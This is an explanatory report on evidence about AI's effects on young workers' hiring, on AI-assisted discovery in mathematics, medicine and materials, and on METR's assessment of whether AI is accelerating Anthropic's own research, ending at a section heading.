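The table shows the estimated gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed quintiles among 22- to 25-year-olds, and how that gap changes when the researchers account for other differences between occupations. The estimates cover November 2022 to June 2026 and include only firms that the researchers could follow from 2018. The intervals come from the study's standard errors.

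| Adjusted for | Gap, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

**Earlier trends.** During the pandemic, young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed occupations. It was up about 13 points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The decline began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by then it had erased the pandemic gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple return to normal would have stopped there. But in their February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, they accept that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024 after adjusting for each firm's overall hiring, and that other causes probably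 explain at least part of the earlier fall.

AI is a more plausible cause of the drop in hiring if the drop began later. In September 2023 fewer than 4% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, so AI could hardly have replaced many recruits by then. The drop that Tucker finds immediately after ChatGPT's release is therefore hard to attribute to AI, unless firms cut back because of what they expected AI to do.

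**Interest rates.** The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet, whose work Brookings reviews, find that job postings in exposed occupations also began to fall in 2022, before the release, and attribute this to higher rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the jobs most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to be among the least exposed to AI. Their measure of rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. However, the gap has kept widening since rates peaked. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline by mid-2025.

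**Remote work.** Employers may hesitate to train beginners they rarely meet. Lambert and Schindler, using online career profiles and job postings, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the ADP data, the link remained. They also found slower growth for young workers in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

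Adjusting for education halves the gap and leaves it on the edge of statistical significance. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may have struggled for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI replaces what people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed quintile has more than 35% graduates. Among occupations with few graduates, young workers' employment still fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, which suggests that education doesn't fully explain the gap.

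The study's sample includes only firms that lasted the whole period, and ADP's customers are larger than average. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed quintiles was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows young workers in exposed jobs doing better than their peers. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights that survey explain part of the difference.

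The gap therefore looks real in office-based industries, but 19% is probably too high for the whole economy. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version, calls the results descriptive and says the researchers cannot yet tell how much AI contributed. It also says that estimates adjusted for firms' overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method.

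### Studies that find little or no effect

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) test whether the Danish firms that use AI are the ones hiring fewer young people. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, workers who used chatbots had fared no differently in earnings or hours from similar workers who didn't, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2% on either. Chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, often a better-paid one.

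Young people's share of jobs in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, by about 0.6 percentage points, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The largest effect compatible with the data is a third of a point at those workplaces. They make up 43% of the total, so chatbots could account for at most

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points,

or about a quarter of the decline. This is strong evidence against the idea that firms adopted chatbots in 2023 and 2024 and then stopped hiring juniors. It does not rule out that firms without chatbots held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve, or lost business to competitors that used it. The data also end in December 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

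The Budget Lab at Yale looked for disruption across the American economy. Brookings reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure stayed steady over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster than it did after computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT. Brookings adds that the mix changed more in the 1910s and in the 1940s and 1950s, as people left farming for factories and offices.

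These results are compatible with the ADP data. A shortfall of less than 1% of jobs would be hard to see in the national mix of occupations. The mix also stays the same if a firm hires a 40-year-old programmer instead of a 23-year-old.

Unemployment among recent graduates also shows little sign of an AI effect. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examined June to August 2026, when the newest graduates were looking for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same after including people who wanted a job but were not actively searching. But a graduate who settles for a less exposed job does not count as unemployed, so this test could miss much of the change that payroll records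 show.

### Studies that find slower hiring

Other recent work supports the finding that exposed workers have more trouble getting hired. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) finds that since language models arrived, rates of finding jobs and switching employers have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026), a Dallas Fed study, uses public survey data instead of payroll records and links exposure to falling employment only among younger workers. It concludes that this decline has raised overall unemployment only slightly.

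French data show both the American and Danish patterns. *Generative AI* (October 2026), a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the French central bank, finds that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, while contract terminations have also declined. It also finds no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026) puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations and notes that jobs people can do remotely are also easier to automate.

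In France and Denmark, young people's employment in exposed occupations has declined, but not noticeably more at firms that use AI. Either something other than AI caused most of the decline, or AI is acting through expectations, competition, or kinds of use that these studies measure poorly.

### Layoffs and call centres

Companies have blamed AI for relatively few layoffs. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people employers typically lay off or discharge each month. Goldman sees AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, though few graphic designers will move into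 those jobs.

Workers' own reports suggest a much larger number. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. That share of the whole workforce would be nearly five million people, more than 20 times Goldman's count. Neither figure is reliable. Only about 40 people in the survey said yes, and workers may not know why they lost a job. DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, also finds that some companies blame AI for cuts they are making for other reasons. Both counts also miss people whom firms never hired, who matter most if the ADP results are right.

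Call centres are a useful test because chatbots can do much of their work. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (Revelio Labs, 2026) finds that employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who move on find other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. But contact centre and business process firms in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026).

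### Telephone operators and routine office work

Connecting telephone calls by hand was once among the most common jobs for young American women. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) studied what happened when AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in over half of its network between 1920 and 1940. Automatic switches had existed since the 1890s but took decades to come into wide use. But once a city's exchange adopted them, most of its operator jobs disappeared almost at once.

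Young women who entered the labour market later were as likely to have a job as before, because secretarial and service work grew. But the operators themselves were more likely than comparable women to be in lower-paid work or out of work ten years later.

Computers reduced routine office and factory work much more slowly. About 40% of working-age Americans had routine jobs in 1979 and 31% in 2014, according to *Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, 2017). *The Dynamics of Disappearing Routine Jobs* (Cortes, Jaimovich, Nekarda and Siu, 2020) shows that the decline came mainly from fewer people moving into routine work from unemployment or from outside the labour force, and that changes among the young mattered most.

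| | Telephone operators, 1920–1940 | Routine work, 1979–2014 | Exposed occupations, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most affected | Young women already in the job | Young people who would once have entered | Workers aged 22 to 25 |
| Speed | Most jobs in a city at once, over two decades nationally | Just under 1% a year | About 3% a year for that age group |
| How jobs went | Employer abolished them | Mainly fewer people entering | Fewer hires |
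| Offsetting growth | Secretarial and service jobs | Jobs at the top and bottom of the pay scale | Less exposed jobs, about two-thirds of the loss |

The speeds are only roughly comparable, because the last column covers one age group and the middle column covers the whole working-age population. Any decline that comes from reduced hiring also looks faster among young workers, because they depend most on new openings. The timing differs more clearly, since routine jobs disappeared mostly during recessions, while employment among young workers in exposed occupations has declined without one.

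The evidence so far fits the way work adjusted to past technologies, and it would even if AI had caused the whole 19% gap. Employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations has held up, pay has barely moved, and other jobs have absorbed much of the loss among the young. If AI were replacing workers across many tasks at once, jobs or pay would fall together in many exposed occupations, with no offsetting demand elsewhere. The harm to the young people affected may be serious, as it was for the telephone operators, but past automation also closed entry-level routes into work.

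A break with the past would first appear as job losses among older workers. *It's not going away* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the ADP data that employment fell by 1.7% among workers aged 31 to 34 in the year to April 2026 and grew by 2% among those aged 35 to 40. If the decline in exposed occupations reaches workers in their forties, and young people can no longer find jobs in less exposed ones, the comparison with routine office work will no longer hold.

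## Is AI speeding up science and invention?

Scientists' work is also exposed to AI, and automating it would affect growth more than automating call centres, because long-run growth depends on new ideas. AI has already proved, often from a single instruction, theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In medicine and materials science, it has sped up the search for promising candidates, but not yet the process of testing which ones work.

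### More researchers for the same progress

In most fields that economists have measured, steady progress takes an ever larger research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two terms:

g = α·S

Here g is the growth rate of, say, chip density or crop yields, S is the effective number of researchers, and α is their research productivity. Chip density kept doubling, but each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means α fell by 7% a year, according to a passage quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2020). For the American economy as a whole, α halves every 13 years, according to the same research, quoted by Warsh in *The great productivity stagnation*.

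The essay *Draft for comment* argues that falling research productivity does not by itself stop growth. Bloom and colleagues explain that large increases in research effort have offset the decline. But effort cannot keep doubling every 13 years if it depends on people, because eventually everyone would have to work in research. A technology that did the research itself would remove this constraint, since companies can add computers much faster than universities can train scientists.

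If AI made every American researcher ten times as productive overnight, the gain would offset about 43 years of declining research productivity (13·log₂10, given a halving every 13 years), but the decline would then continue. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, so spending on AI counts as effort. By their measure, AI raises research productivity only if it yields more than the people the same money could have hired.

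Earlier instruments sped up particular steps of research, and people still did the rest. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria through a microscope in the 1670s, but doctors took another two centuries to accept that bacteria cause disease. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, which the computer then checked.

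### Four results from autumn 2026

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems in addition to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize.

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 math problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model made progress on about 9% of them. Most results came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing used for the average result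 at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If failed attempts used as much, the total is about 32 hours for each problem on which the model made progress.

Later that month, two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle with n on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for each of three switches, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, and the hypothesis held that the number of steps must grow exponentially with n for any method. OpenAI's model found a method that avoids exponential growth. Anthropic published its own method, discovered by an internal Claude model, in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The number of steps it takes is 2 raised to an exponent that grows more slowly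 than n.

The refutation matters for theory because researchers assumed the hypothesis in many proofs that other problems are hard, but it does not make computers faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a puzzle that large.

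OpenAI also settled how fast large matrices, or tables of numbers, can be multiplied, an operation used throughout scientific computing and AI. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for n-by-n matrices. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes a method from October that lowers the exponent to 9/4 and a proof from November that no method can lower it further. For sufficiently large matrices, doubling n now multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 5.2 under the previous record and 8 under the schoolbook method.

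On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a standard estimate. Alpöge found the proof with Claude over months of work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts how Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is the most famous of these results, but OpenAI's October papers are better evidence that AI can make discoveries with little human direction.

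### Why cheap checking matters

Many of these results came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking used to be slow. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees were only 99% certain that the proof was correct. Hales then led a project to write a formal proof, which took until 2014.

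AI now writes the formal proofs as well. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

A simple calculation shows why this speeds up discovery. If generating a candidate costs G, testing it costs T, and a share s of candidates turn out to be right, each confirmed discovery costs

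(G + T) / s

Generating results cheaply with AI pays off only where testing them is cheap too. Suppose an AI system writes proofs for $100 each, one in ten is right, and a referee's time costs $3,000 per proof. Each confirmed theorem then costs $31,000, and halving the price of writing proofs saves less than 2%. If a computer can check each proof for $10 instead, a confirmed theorem costs $1,100.

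OpenAI's release shows the difference checking makes. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. The day after the release, the company withdrew three papers that had no Lean code because they were affected by a sign error. The error invalidated one paper's argument and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

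Lean code still needs some human scrutiny. In the Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks whether the code states the right theorem, whether it compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The first question matters because Lean will accept a false statement, though not a proof of it. One example is a careless version of Fermat's Last Theorem that lets the numbers be zero, which is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

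The Riemann proof passed all of these tests within a day, although it is 17 million lines long. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that the code proves the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that are formally proven never to accept a false proof.

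AI also helps people check proofs written in ordinary prose. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and an expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of Vakil's post, several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft and had reported them, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

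### Proofs that nobody has read

Understanding has not sped up as much as proving. Written versions of Alpöge's proof exceeded 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the code. 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Impagliazzo called the first version of OpenAI's refutation completely unreadable. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) produced a clearer version, and they plan a working group to write one that people can follow in full.

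This matters because mathematicians value a proof largely for the methods it gives them for the next problem. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned in September that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. In November he ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had understood them, and put the Riemann proof last (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Lean experts have similar worries about code. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's help but expect a rushed effort to formalise everything to do lasting damage.

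A sceptic could also see the October release as a one-off. Mathematicians had built up lists of open problems over decades, and the model solved those within its reach. The other 91% are presumably harder, as we would expect from Bloom and colleagues' research. The matrix exponent and the Riemann hypothesis were both settled within the next seven weeks, which suggests that AI can solve more than the easy problems. But a few months of results cannot show whether the pace will last.

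### Proteins, drugs and hurricanes

In the laboratory sciences, AI's clearest success is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years, and researchers had determined roughly 200,000 in half a century. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million. Jumper, Evans and colleagues trained the system on experimentally determined shapes, so it built on decades of laboratory work (*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, 2021).

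Thousandfold gains in a single research step have happened before. The cost of sequencing a human genome, for example, fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $1,000 in the late 2010s. People also still do much of the testing of AlphaFold's predictions. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024) compared the predictions with experimental data and found that even some high-confidence ones were wrong in places. Their title calls the predictions "valuable hypotheses" that speed up experiments but do not replace them.

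Drug development shows how little a faster early step can achieve. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) found in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over part of that period, new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year. Companies had far more candidate drugs but no faster way to learn which ones would help patients.

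Rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease, is the most advanced test so far of whether AI changes this. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule, and says it had a candidate within 18 months. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 12-week trial with 71 patients. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 in patients on a placebo, but each of those two groups had fewer than 20 patients.

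The first patient in the Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, received a dose on 9 September 2026. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) reports that the lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well. That would be eight to nine years after the first human dose. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) puts the average time from first human trial to approval at about eight years.

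If a drug takes four years to design and eight to test, cutting design to 18 months shortens the total by about a fifth, and even instant design would shorten it by only a third. AI could help more by picking drugs that are more likely to work, because most drugs that enter trials fail. Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, 4 of 10 had passed, which is about average.

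AI is already in everyday use in weather forecasting, where forecasters learn within days whether a prediction was right. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Google DeepMind's model makes three-day hurricane forecasts as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) found that general forecasts had been gaining about one day per decade, so this one-day gain equals roughly ten years of ordinary progress. Michael Lowry reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, through early September, the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% better than the center's official ones.

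### New materials and a discredited study

Claims about new materials have held up less well. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a system called GNoME to predict 2.2 million crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. The materials scientists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined a sample of the predictions and reported "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility". Many were small variations on known compounds.

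The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to make predicted materials and software to identify the products. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that in about two-thirds of the reported successes, the software had probably misidentified a known compound whose atoms are less neatly ordered than predicted.

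A study of a company laboratory that seemed to supply the missing evidence has been discredited. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* in November 2024. It reported that an AI tool had been assigned at random among 1,018 scientists at a large American firm, and that those who had it discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Leading economists praised the paper and newspapers covered it widely. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. Its figures still appear in older articles about AI and innovation, but they are not evidence that AI speeds up invention.

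### More papers on fewer topics

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a roughly 5% narrower range of topics, and researchers engaged less with one another's work. A likely reason is that AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws people towards established questions. The comparison does not prove that AI caused the higher output, since ambitious scientists may take up new tools first.

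Chatbots have since made papers easier to write, whatever they contain. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined two million preprints, papers that researchers post before journals review them. Researchers who appeared to have started using chatbots then posted 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. Among papers written with a chatbot's help, those with more sophisticated language were less likely to be published in a journal, the reverse of the usual pattern.

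Monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, while its moderators saw more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), its announcement, calls the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152 (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, Times Higher Education, 2026). Counting papers would suggest that scientific output was growing by about 40% a year. Bloom and colleagues avoid this error by measuring results such as chip density and crop yields. No comparable series yet shows a jump that economists could credit to AI.

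### Verdicts by field

| Field | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | Different in kind, for solving problems that people pose | New results dry up once models have worked through the existing lists |
| Protein structures | Inside the historical range for scientific instruments | Biologists stop needing experiments to confirm most predictions |
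| Weather forecasting | Faster on the same kind of curve | Forecasts gain another day every year or two |
| Drugs | Not yet observable | AI-designed drugs pass late trials far more often than others |
| Materials | Not yet observable | Manufacturers adopt compounds that AI predicted |

In mathematics, AI breaks the pattern of past technologies, regardless of how important the problems it solved were. No earlier tool could take a question that experts had failed to answer and return a proof without further help. But people still chose nearly all of the questions, so even in this field AI has automated only part of the job.

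So far, automated invention has produced discoveries mainly in two neighbouring fields where computers can easily test answers, though it should produce them in many. Better models alone will not bring the same success in medicine, because a patient's lungs take just as long to respond to a drug designed by AI as to any other. Fields whose experiments run on computers, such as AI research, are more likely to come next.

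## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI research is well suited to automation because researchers can soon tell from a test score whether a change has helped. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. A one-off doubling would be a large gain, but it would fit the pattern of steam, electricity and the computer. AI will break that pattern if better models keep speeding up the work on their successors, so that progress continues to accelerate.

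### Engines, lathes and chips

People have used technologies to improve those same technologies for centuries. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine to pump water out of an English coal mine. It burned coal and let miners dig deeper for more. In the 1770s John Wilkinson's boring machine cut cylinders accurate enough for James Watt's engine, and Wilkinson then bought a Watt engine to blow air into an iron furnace. Machinists use lathes to make parts for better lathes, and engineers design new chips on computers that run on older chips.

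In all these cases, people did most of the work. A better pump lowered one of the costs of mining, but miners still dug the coal and engineers still had to invent the next engine. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that AI may contribute more to its successor than earlier technologies did. As AI takes over more research tasks, each advance speeds up a larger share of the work. Developers can also put improved software to use almost immediately, while better chips take years to manufacture.

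Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the loop with an equation, simplified here:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·L^λ

In the equation dA/dt = θL^λA^φ, A is the quality of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and φ measures how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. Suppose AI does all the research, and better software lets the same computers run proportionally more AI researchers. L then grows in proportion to A, so A improves at a rate proportional to A^(φ+λ). The percentage growth rate of A rises only if φ + λ is above 1, or equivalently if the "returns to research effort", r = λ/(1 − φ), are above 1.

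If λ is 1 and r is 0.8, each doubling of software quality takes 19% longer than the last. At an r of 1.2 it takes 11% less time, and at 1.9, 28% less. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though the data are sparse. These figures apply when AI does all the research, and the feedback loop is weaker as long as people do much of it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

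METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about fifteen interviews and on internal data about benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free tokens for the work but did not otherwise pay it. METR studied records of unreleased models but did not try the models itself.

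The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. The table compares the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
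| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the old rate, one year brings as much progress as almost two years did before. The 95% interval understates the total uncertainty because, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the error in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed spread of task difficulty, and most of the spreads tried fit the data about equally well. Brinsa also reports that the team was not unanimous about the overall judgement.

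METR gives two possible reasons why the figure drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look more impressive.

Unreleased models strengthen the case that the pace has changed. The data from public models alone could reflect a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with no other change in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule out this explanation, and notes that newer ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

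METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. On that guess, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, and AI adds the other 0.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest. A similar jump had a different cause in 2024, when companies began to train reasoning models and progress on Epoch AI's index nearly doubled in speed.

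Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said these details could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledges that readers must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

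Even if the estimate is right, it covers only one company and tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. METR says the link to wider real-world ability is uncertain, and that Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on more and more of the benchmarks.

### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic's disclosures show automation rising quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. According to an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, the share exceeded 90% in September. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

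The amount of code written is a poor measure of research output. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's time-horizon study, points out that faster coding can raise output only up to a limit if other work is a strict bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time writing code, and every project needs as much of the other work as before, even instant coding would only double the number of projects. A 45-fold rise in code therefore means people use code much more freely, for example to test ideas they would once have skipped. A researcher told METR that staff used to drop some experiments because each took a day or two to program.

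Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a more direct measure, the share of research and development led by AI. The company estimates, using ratings from its own models, that this share rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August, with people still supervising the work at a high level. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although staff described "signs of life". In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defined recursive self-improvement as a system autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and said, "We are not there yet".

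Acceleration can begin well before that point, and Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for it. Cotra (2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automated research must be a plausible cause.

In August Anthropic said in the public version of its risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that METR, using the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

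On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and does not independently confirm METR's figure. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to be optimistic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement.

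### Cotra's calculation

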